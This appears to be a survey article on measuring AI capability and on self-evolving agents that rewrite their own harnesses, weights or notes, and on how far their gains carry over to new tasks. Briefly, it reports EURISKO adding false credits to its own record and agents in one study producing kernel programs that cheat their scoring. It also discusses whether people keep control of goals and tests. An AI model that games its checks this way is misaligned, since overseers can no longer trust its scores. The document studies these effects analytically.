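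The biggest limitation is that METR's older task set consists mainly of software problems that have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons in those areas grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

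*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle the companies' own work. According to Faisal's summary, the models' time horizons at 80% success were roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long. Some real assignments may be impossible for anyone, which would shorten the internal horizons regardless of the model's ability. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so at least part of the gap is probably real.

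### One number for many abilities

The time horizon covers one broad kind of work. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a wider range of abilities, using a psychological definition of AGI that takes a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide human cognition into ten domains, test a model in each and add up the results, with 100% representing the level of that adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

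The total includes large differences between abilities. Models did very well in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but poorly in speed and in storing long-term memories, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). Poor long-term memory matters particularly for self-evolving agents, which are supposed to remember and build on what they have done.

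Both figures describe models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the 57% measured in 2025 is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The test would also be of limited use for detecting superintelligence, because its scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult.

Another approach drops the human standard and combines existing benchmarks. Each benchmark covers only a small part of the range of ability, so two very weak models both score close to 0%, and two very strong models both score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting all the scores together. The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on this method.

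The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Take an easy benchmark with *D* = 0 and a hard one with *D* = 3, both with a slope of 1. An old model with *C* = 0 should get 50% on the easy benchmark, and a new one with *C* = 4 should get 73% on the hard one. If nobody ever tested them on the same benchmark, their scores alone wouldn't reveal how far apart they are. But a third model that took both, scoring 88% and 27%, must have a capability of about 2 and shows how much harder the second benchmark is. With enough overlaps like this, Ho and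 colleagues can place models from many years on one scale.

The index's scale, however, has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside them, such as human time. The scale ranks models against each other but not against people. People could be added if enough of them took the same benchmarks, but many benchmarks lack human baselines.

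A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee competent office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

### Above the best mathematicians, below a competent employee

AI most clearly exceeds the best people in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it.

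The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them takes up much of the time in scientific computing and AI. The exponent determines how the work grows with the size of the grid. Doubling the grid's width means 2³ = 8 times as many steps with the schoolbook method, and 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, times as many with the best possible method for very large grids. After decades of work, people had found methods with an exponent of about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The AI found a better method than the experts had and proved that an exponent of 2 is impossible.

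The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved the conjecture on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list this proof alongside OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

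These results meet a stricter test than beating one expert, because whole research fields had worked on some of the problems for decades. However, the results show AI's ability at its peak, and a list of successes leaves out the problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. Benchmarks help a little. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, so its successes in mathematics are not just luck.

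In programming, AI's lead over people is mainly in speed and volume. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a system that found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A large team of people could presumably do either job, but would take far longer.

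Models do much worse when the work depends on judgement. In METR's new task set, models had to design tests of AI systems for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these tests useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

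Strong models can also show poor judgement during technical work. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The same model had just solved software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before.

Physical tasks are another weak area. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Physical ability doesn't matter for superintelligence as Morris and colleagues define it, since they include only non-physical tasks, but it would matter under definitions that cover everything people do.

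Researchers often call such a profile "jagged", and one explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation, because the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. But the explanation can't be complete, because a simulator can easily check whether a robot has completed its task, and the best language model still failed in 39 of 100 attempts.

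## How does an agent change itself?

Existing self-evolving agents differ mainly in which part of themselves they change and how they decide whether to keep a change. They also differ in how much of this process people still run, which matters for any claim that it could continue to superintelligence without people.

### The formal definition

Gao and colleagues describe an agent system with four components:

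Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

The system contains one or more nodes, each a step where a language model does part of the work. The index *i* numbers the nodes, and the braces mean there is one such item for each node.

- **Γ** is the architecture, which determines the order in which the nodes run and what they pass to each other.
- **ψᵢ** is the language model at node *i*, including its weights.
- **Cᵢ** is the context that this model reads, such as its instructions and stored memories.
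- **Wᵢ** is the set of tools that the node can use.

A task 𝒯 consists of an environment and a goal. For a programming agent, the environment might be a computer with a faulty program on it, and the goal might be a user's request to repair it. Each attempt produces a trajectory τ, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and feedback *r*, which can be a score or a written comment. Feedback can come from outside the system, as when a test fails, or from within it, as when the agent rates its own confidence.

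A self-evolving strategy *f* then turns the old system into a new one:

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

Here *j* is the task number. Suppose the agent fails to repair a program because it tested the program with an outdated version of Python. The strategy could add a warning to the agent's memory (a change to *C*), give the agent a script that checks the version (*W*), insert a checking step before every repair (Γ), or train the model on a corrected attempt (ψ).

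The designer looks for the strategy that achieves the highest total utility over a run of tasks:

max over *f* of Σ U(Πⱼ, 𝒯ⱼ), with the sum running from *j* = 0 to *n*

U(Π, 𝒯) scores how well the system does on a task, and can include speed and robustness as well as accuracy. Because the sum includes every task, slow learning lowers the total. Suppose an agent starts with a score of 0.5. One strategy adds a quick note to its memory after the first task, which raises all later scores to 0.6. Another collects data for retraining, so the first four scores stay at 0.5 and the fifth rises to 0.9. Both strategies total 2.9 over five tasks. If the scores then stay at 0.6 and 0.9, retraining gives the higher total over any longer run.

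The strategy *f* has no index, so the agent changes from task to task while the rule for changing it stays the same. Recursive self-improvement is still possible, because the agent is one of the inputs to *f*. If the rule is "let the agent edit its own code", a better agent may make better edits under the same rule. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), which classifies agents by how much of themselves they can revise, gives the updater its own index, so the updater can change too. Its Levels 2 and 3 correspond to Yudkowsky's weakly and strongly self-improving processes, since the updater improves only at Level 3. Even then, the procedure that improves the updater may be fixed, or it may revise itself.

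Gao and colleagues set three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. First, its updates must depend on its own experience and target its own limitations. This excludes standard distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers regardless of its own mistakes.

Second, the updates must persist and change how the agent behaves. An agent that gets a better answer by thinking longer hasn't evolved. The next user gets the same model as before (*递归自我改进*, 2026, an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu).

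Third, the agent must be able to explore or start learning on its own, even if it also uses data that people collected. Few systems do this without help, so Gao and colleagues don't enforce a strict threshold. Their survey covers everything from "proto-evolution", such as repeatedly revising instructions in response to feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses and rebuilds itself with no human involvement. Inclusion in the survey is therefore weak evidence that a system is autonomous.

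The definition requires an agent to aim to improve its future performance, but the attempt may fail. Self-modification alone is not new. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Roman Yampolskiy's classification, whose lowest level includes polymorphic computer viruses, which alter their own code without necessarily getting better at anything.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

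The Darwin Gödel Machine, released in May 2025, is a programming agent that edits its own harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could only display or replace a whole file at a time. The experiment ran for 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

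1. **Pick a parent.** An archive holds the starting agent and all its working descendants. A selection program picks one at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far. Even the weakest agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. **Find a weakness.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature that might have helped. The proposal becomes its next programming task.
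3. **Edit the code.** The parent builds the feature into its own code, and the result is a new agent, the child.
4. **Test the child.** The child first attempts ten benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts more. On SWE-bench, the set of real software problems, the next stage adds 50 tasks, and a child that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive gets another 140.
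5. **Keep or discard it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

The staged tests save money because testing can cost more than making the changes. Huxiu cites a study called *RSI Tax* in which verification accounted for 75–94% of the cost of self-improvement. Even with staged testing, one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

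The success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the first agent and the best agent on the full Polyglot benchmark, which solved 14.2% and 30.7% of the tasks, respectively.

The lower figure is the better estimate, because when a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, the winner's score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset used to guide the search, so the 50.0% may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

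The agent made sensible but ordinary changes to itself. It learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a specific piece of text instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a problem, taking earlier ones into account, and having a model choose the best. With such changes it matched the best openly available SWE-bench agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, and on Polyglot it beat Aider, an agent people had refined for over a year. It still fell short of the best commercial agents. The experiment therefore automated work that human engineers had already done, starting from a deliberately simple agent.

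The language model's weights never changed, and the agent could not edit the archive, the rule for picking parents or the benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine later versions that rewrite their own training code and produce new models, but left this out because of the cost and complexity.

They also assume that a better score on programming tasks means a better ability to self-improve, because editing one's own code is a programming task. This is plausible for the editing itself, but the agent also has to decide which feature is worth building, while a benchmark task comes with the problem already stated. The assumption is weaker still for the Polyglot run, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the code and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks, so the score didn't measure how well the agent performed with the model that did the editing.

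### Proofs instead of tests

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored. It starts with a formal description of itself and its surroundings and searches for such proofs while it works. The design borrows from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves and to other formal statements.

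The proof must account for the long-term effects of a rewrite, including its effects on later rewrites. The machine therefore doesn't need one program to improve its behaviour, a second to improve the first, and so on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* says these levels collapse into one, because the same kind of theorem justifies a change to any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

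Genewein and colleagues mention two limits. The machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and it is subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. These imply that for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, there are true statements the system cannot prove. A change could therefore be beneficial even if the machine can never prove that it is.

The larger, practical obstacle is the difficulty of proving that a change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that a tool that runs tests automatically might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the agent's model was trained. To prove that the tool helps, the agent would have to derive how a network with billions of weights behaves across all the tasks it might face. It is much easier to add the tool and count how many tasks the agent solves.

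A Gödel machine with a correct description of its world would never adopt a change that lowered its expected utility. Testing can't guarantee this, because a change can score well on a benchmark by luck, as the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% on Polyglot suggests. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm", from the 1990s, is a compromise that needs no proof in advance but undoes past self-modifications if the rate of reward doesn't keep rising in the long run.

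### Changes to code and design

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement and compare them to the ways human abilities grew. "Genetic" improvement changes the code and designs of AI systems, "memetic" improvement adds to the data they can use, and "cooperative" improvement divides labour among the systems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of the genetic kind. People cannot quickly rewrite their genes, but an AI system can edit its code within minutes, so Genewein and colleagues think this kind could matter much more for AI than it has for humans since our species appeared.

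Newer systems of this kind also mostly edit the harness. Huxiu reports that ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. Changes to the learning algorithm are rarer. Most agents tested on AI4AI-Bench still did not modify the core algorithm, according to another Huxiu overview, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026).

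One reason to start with the harness is convenience. Ren and colleagues describe changes to it as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, though new weights consolidate what the agent has learned across many tasks. If a new harness feature fails, a program can restore the previous file. A bad training run can affect many abilities at once, and the damage can't be traced to a single line.

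Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to algorithms. A language model writes variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better variants become starting points for the next ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster methods for multiplying matrices and with improvements to the circuits of chips in production. They call this kind of search a "concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement".

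AlphaEvolve improves a program that people give it, but the language model that proposes changes to the program stays the same. A faster way to multiply matrices can contribute to recursive self-improvement, but only after someone builds it into the software or chips that run the next model.

Improvement through chip design is even slower. OpenAI reports that AI has improved the power use, performance and area of chip designs by up to about 14%, according to Huxiu. These gains reach a model only after a factory has made the chips, so each round takes far longer than editing a harness.

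### Changes to accumulated data

Memetic improvement works like human culture. Genewein and colleagues count any stored result that saves later effort as part of it, such as a proof, a software tool or a note about an earlier attempt. These results can accumulate without any change to the agent's design.

The simplest way for an agent to change itself is to keep notes. An agent using a method called Reflexion writes down what went wrong after a failure and reads the note before its next attempt. An agent can also save a working script as a tool, so that it doesn't have to solve the same problem again. People can read, correct or delete these notes and scripts. But a note only helps if the agent finds it at the right moment and interprets it correctly, and a wrong note can make the agent repeat an error indefinitely.

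An agent can make its experience more permanent by training on it. The classic example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search program explores where they lead, usually finding a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its guesses closer to the results of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way with a fixed design, which is why Genewein and colleagues classify it under data rather than code.

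Developers use the same pattern with language models. A model spends a long time on a problem, a filter keeps the good solutions, and training makes the model more likely to produce such solutions straight away. STaR applied this to written reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, lists STaR among training loops that use self-generated data. WebRL, the system for website errands, also trains on experience.

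The filter is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model's performance levels off or even declines if developers repeatedly train it on its own unfiltered output. AlphaZero avoids this because the rules of the game determine who has won, so a mistaken evaluation of a position eventually makes it lose games. A model that trains on its own history essays has no comparable check.

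A more radical approach skips the training data. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly. Huxiu reports that it improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen before. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, whose score on an image benchmark rose from 7% to 70%. The gain in mathematics is smaller but matters more for superintelligence, because the repair restored a lost ability rather than adding a new one. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that substantial self-improvement begins only in a system that is already quite capable.

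Self-Rewriting doesn't fit well into the three kinds, because the model's design stays the same and the change doesn't come from a growing store of data. If direct editing became reliable, a model could alter its abilities almost as quickly as an agent now alters its harness, so harness changes would have less of a practical advantage.

### Division of labour

Cooperative improvement depends on specialisation. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also having to farm or hunt for food, however many scientific texts were available. The effort that specialists save can let a group support more members and create roles it couldn't sustain before. The process becomes recursive if the new roles save further effort.

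In Gao and colleagues' notation, this is a change to the architecture Γ, which determines how the nodes work together. It differs from running more copies of an agent on a fixed budget, where the added coordination eventually outweighs the benefit of another copy.

There is little evidence of such a loop so far. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. A programmer agent and a reviewer agent with the same weights are likely to miss the same mistakes. Training a separate model for each role would make the agents more specialized, but would also cost more. Genewein and colleagues don't know how large a part this mechanism will play in AI's development.

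### Degrees of autonomy

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a five-level scale for self-improving AI in the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 add decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts once people are using it. At Level 5, AI can redesign the improvement process itself. One motive for such systems, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, is the rising cost of developing advanced models.

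The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level. Three quarters (75.4%) were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5. A paper can describe a system that redesigns its improvement process without showing that the redesign helps for long, so the Level 5 papers don't show that 29 teams have built an AI that can take over its own development. Sustaining gains over several generations of models is still an open problem.

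The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to assign to a single level. It finds its own weaknesses and chooses the fixes, as at Level 2. It also rewrites the code it uses to rewrite itself, which is a small part of redesigning the improvement process, as at Level 5. But it cannot influence what its language model learns, so it skips most of Levels 3 and 4.

Level numbers also mean different things in different schemes. Level 3 is full recursive self-improvement in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, but in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and online research, it means that AI manages routine work while people approve the consequential decisions. Nine core contributors to the model rated AI's autonomy in 11 types of development work on a five-level scale. The resulting levels ranged from 2, where AI carries out procedures that people specify, to 4, where it plans and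 revises its own work within goals and limits that people set. No type of work reached Level 5, where AI also chooses the research goals. These are the developers' own impressions of one project, and the scale ignores the quality of the work, but the spread shows that a single level for a whole company or model would hide much of the variation between types of work.

A more useful description of a loop lists what each side controls. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey with the same main title as the July one, compares systems by what they update, what feedback they use, what later versions inherit and what remains under external control. Applied to some of the systems above, this gives the following picture:

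| System | What changes and carries over | Feedback | What people set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Written notes | Results of earlier attempts | The model, the tasks and the method of taking notes |
| WebRL | Model weights | Success or failure on website errands | The training algorithm and the method for generating tasks |
| AlphaZero | Network weights | Results of games against itself | The game, the network's design and the search method |
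| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness code | Benchmark scores and logs | The model, the benchmark and the rule for picking parents |
| AlphaEvolve | A collection of programs | Automatic scores | The problem and the scoring program |

In every row, people choose the goal, what counts as success, which parts the system may change, and how much computing power it gets.

Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a sceptic named Yang, who says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the intermediate steps itself. With today's models, Yang says, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial counterexample, since it chose its own new features. But people had already decided that it should edit its harness and become better at programming, so the objection still applies to those larger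 decisions.

Researchers are giving agents more control over their own development. The July survey cites an Anthropic essay that describes this progression in stages. People wrote all the code before 2023, then chatbots helped them, then agents wrote it independently, and today's agents delegate work to other agents. In the last stage, agents would design and train their own successors. Huxiu similarly describes researchers gradually letting systems modify their memories, weights, feedback signals, harnesses and training material, while the goals and the final evaluation have stayed outside the systems' control.

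People may choose to keep some decisions for themselves even when AI systems are very advanced. In *The Last AI Built by Humans*, people can still set objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases at Level 5. "Built" in the title therefore refers to the development work, which an AI could take over while people keep authority over the result.

The tests are best kept out of the system's reach, because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better at anything. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, which could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, had a version of this problem in the early 1980s, when it learned to add false credits to the record of which rules had made discoveries. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

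## Do the gains carry over to tasks the agent did not practise on?

Even if an agent cannot tamper with its tests, it can improve its scores in ways that don't help on other tasks. A result is stronger evidence that gains carry over when the test tasks differ more from the tasks that guided the improvement.

### Three grades of generalisation

Self-evolving agents can most easily raise their scores on the selection tasks, which are used to decide which changes to keep. Part of such a gain is luck, as was probably true for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, and that part can be large. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good versions of an agent, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests each version on 60 tasks. The scores average 50% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of the 100 typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average,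 at roughly 66%, so the search appears to have gained 16 points although nothing has improved. The rest of a gain may be real but limited to the selection tasks, such as when the agent adds a rule that fits a quirk of one task.

Held-out tasks are test tasks that played no part in choosing among versions of the agent. A score on held-out tasks from the same benchmark is not inflated by the luck that helped the winning version get chosen, or by rules that fit only individual earlier tasks. But the tasks in a benchmark usually share a format, a set of tools and a way of marking, so an agent can still score better through habits that work only on that benchmark. A different kind of task lacks those shared features, so only a more general improvement helps there.

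In *DarwinX*, a Salesforce report, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) show how much of a gain can disappear at the first of these steps. They evolved a harness on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, where agents work through a computer's command line. On the training tasks used to screen new versions, the score rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, the starting harness solved 25 and the evolved one solved 28. That is a gain of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 50 on the training tasks, and with so few held-out tasks it could be chance.

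In another experiment, Zhang, Dai and colleagues evolved a harness on 300 artificial tasks in ten web applications, then tested it on 1,260 tasks from an existing benchmark. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. The tasks and the scoring method were new but the applications were the same, so the test was harder than an ordinary held-out set and easier than an unfamiliar kind of work.

### AIDE² and the weather model

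The best evidence that gains can carry over more widely comes from AIDE², the system that ran unattended for eight days. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). They started from an existing agent called AIDE, which tries one change after another to a program to raise a numerical score. In AIDE², one such agent rewrites the harness of another.

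The selection tasks came from three areas: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version had the same budget for a given task, so none could score higher by using a larger one. Each was graded on data it never saw while working. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible data and failed only on the hidden data.

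The run began with a pared-down version of AIDE. The system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection. ALE-Bench consists of contest puzzles, MLE-Bench of data-science competitions and FML-Bench of machine-learning research problems, so all three resemble the selection tasks. In the fourth test, which is based on WeatherBench 2 and does not resemble the selection tasks, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Its score reflects how much better the forecasts become at ranges of one to 15 days. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks, and the margins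 are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting version | Version from step 47 | Final version (step 85) | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

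The final version beat the starting version on every benchmark, but its lead over the human-designed agent was less consistent. The two were level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench was about the size of the measurement error. The gap on ALE-Bench was large, but the human-designed agent did no better there than the starting version, so it was a weak baseline.

The weather result is the most striking, but it rests on a single task that each agent attempted three times. Both evolved versions found the same family of changes to the weather model's numerical methods every time, while the starting version and the human-designed agent each found a comparable solution at most once. Evolution therefore made the agent more reliable at finding a solution that was already within reach. The subject was new, but the agent still followed the same routine of editing a program, running it, reading the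 score and trying again.

The accepted changes suggest why the gains carried over. The starting version always built on its highest-scoring program and pasted the full record of earlier attempts into its prompts. The final version divides its effort among five broad strategies and uses a short summary instead of the full record. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts on any task. This is only a plausible explanation, since Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components of the final version drive its performance.

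The gains also carried over to other models. Selection used Gemini 3 Flash, while the weather test used Gemini 3.1 Pro and FML-Bench used GPT-5.4. In a separate comparison on ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

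The final agent also cheated less often than the starting version on a new kind of task, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. Srikanth and colleagues checked for cheating because selecting agents by score could have favoured those that exploit flaws in the scoring. They counted a program as a cheat if it looked faster in isolation but lost more than half of its speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the starting version to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent.

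The outside tests were fairly cheap. With limits of $5 per attempt on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on the weather task, they cost at most $875 per agent. FML-Bench had a limit of 100 steps instead. Evolution costs more because the system has to grade every working rewrite on the whole set of selection tasks several times. The outside scores all come from versions produced in one run, the one that accepted the most rewrites, so it is uncertain how typical they are.

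### From one set of programming tasks to another

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between programming benchmarks. Their system edits its own harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Earlier systems typically base each edit on one failed attempt, but the Mendel Gödel Machine can also use two attempts, either by one agent at different tasks or by two agents at the same task. If an agent makes the same mistake on different tasks, the cause is more likely to be a general fault than chance.

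With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, success on the 60 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. Liu and colleagues then stopped changing the harness and tested it on parts of two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents have to find their way around large programs, success rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers many programming languages, it rose from 41.7% to 55.0%. These gains of 10.0 and 13.3 points are about a quarter to a third of the 42-point gain on Polyglot.

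A rival system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, learns from one failure at a time. It started from the same agent and used the same model and the same number of evaluations and edits. It gained 27 points on Polyglot but only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and it lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Both systems did well on Polyglot, so the difference between them shows only on the other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few independent runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

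Zhang, Dai and colleagues report a similar transfer from command-line tasks to SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software problems. Their evolved harness solved 84.2% of the problems, compared with 80.8% for a reference harness. But evolution had not started from the reference harness, so the 3.4-point difference doesn't measure what evolution added.

### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

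*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of evolving a harness, each from two starting harnesses and on two benchmarks, one with banking tasks and one with command-line tasks. This gave 16 lineages, all using GPT-5.4. Each final agent attempted every task eight times, and its reliability is the average share of attempts that succeeded.

Reliability rose in 12 of the 16 lineages on the training tasks, in 10 on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, and in 7 on a different but related benchmark. The changes on the different benchmarks were small, between −2.3 and +3.1 points. This is the clearest sign within a single study that gains shrink as the test tasks become less like the training tasks.

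All 16 final agents solved some tasks that their starting versions had never solved, and failed every attempt at others that the starting versions had sometimes solved. In one lineage on the banking tasks, reliability rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover is due to chance, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts may well fail all of the next eight. But when Wang and colleagues read the records, they also found real changes in behaviour, such as agents becoming better at preserving files or worse at following exact requirements. They argue that a new instruction affects everything the agent does, while the feedback on it comes from only a few tasks.

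*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on some scientific problems improves performance on others. Four self-improving systems practised on tasks from 38 scientific datasets, then attempted 20 new modelling tasks in physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and earth and space sciences. Each system practised in six ways, for example on tasks from only one science, which produced 24 evolved versions. A score of 0.5 matches a reference solution, and 1 is perfect.

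The evolved states scored between 3.34% lower and 2.62% higher than the starting versions. Half of the changes were negative, and every state did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. This is close to what we would expect if practice had no overall effect, because chance alone would make about half of the tasks come out worse. If the errors before and after practice are independent, none of the 24 overall changes is as large as twice its standard error. One system improved in all six states and another declined in all six, but this is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because each system's six comparisons use the same measurement of its starting version.

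Some effects on individual sciences were too large to be explained by chance, and Xu and colleagues traced several of them to particular lessons. During practice, a system called HyperAgents had chosen models that looked more accurate than they were, so it stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several were nearly tied. One test task was to estimate the flow of carbon dioxide for every half-hour of a year from the weather at the time. With only three years of data for comparing models, many were nearly tied, so in two of three runs the system submitted the historical average for the month and time of day, which ignores the weather. All three runs scored lower than every run of the starting version.

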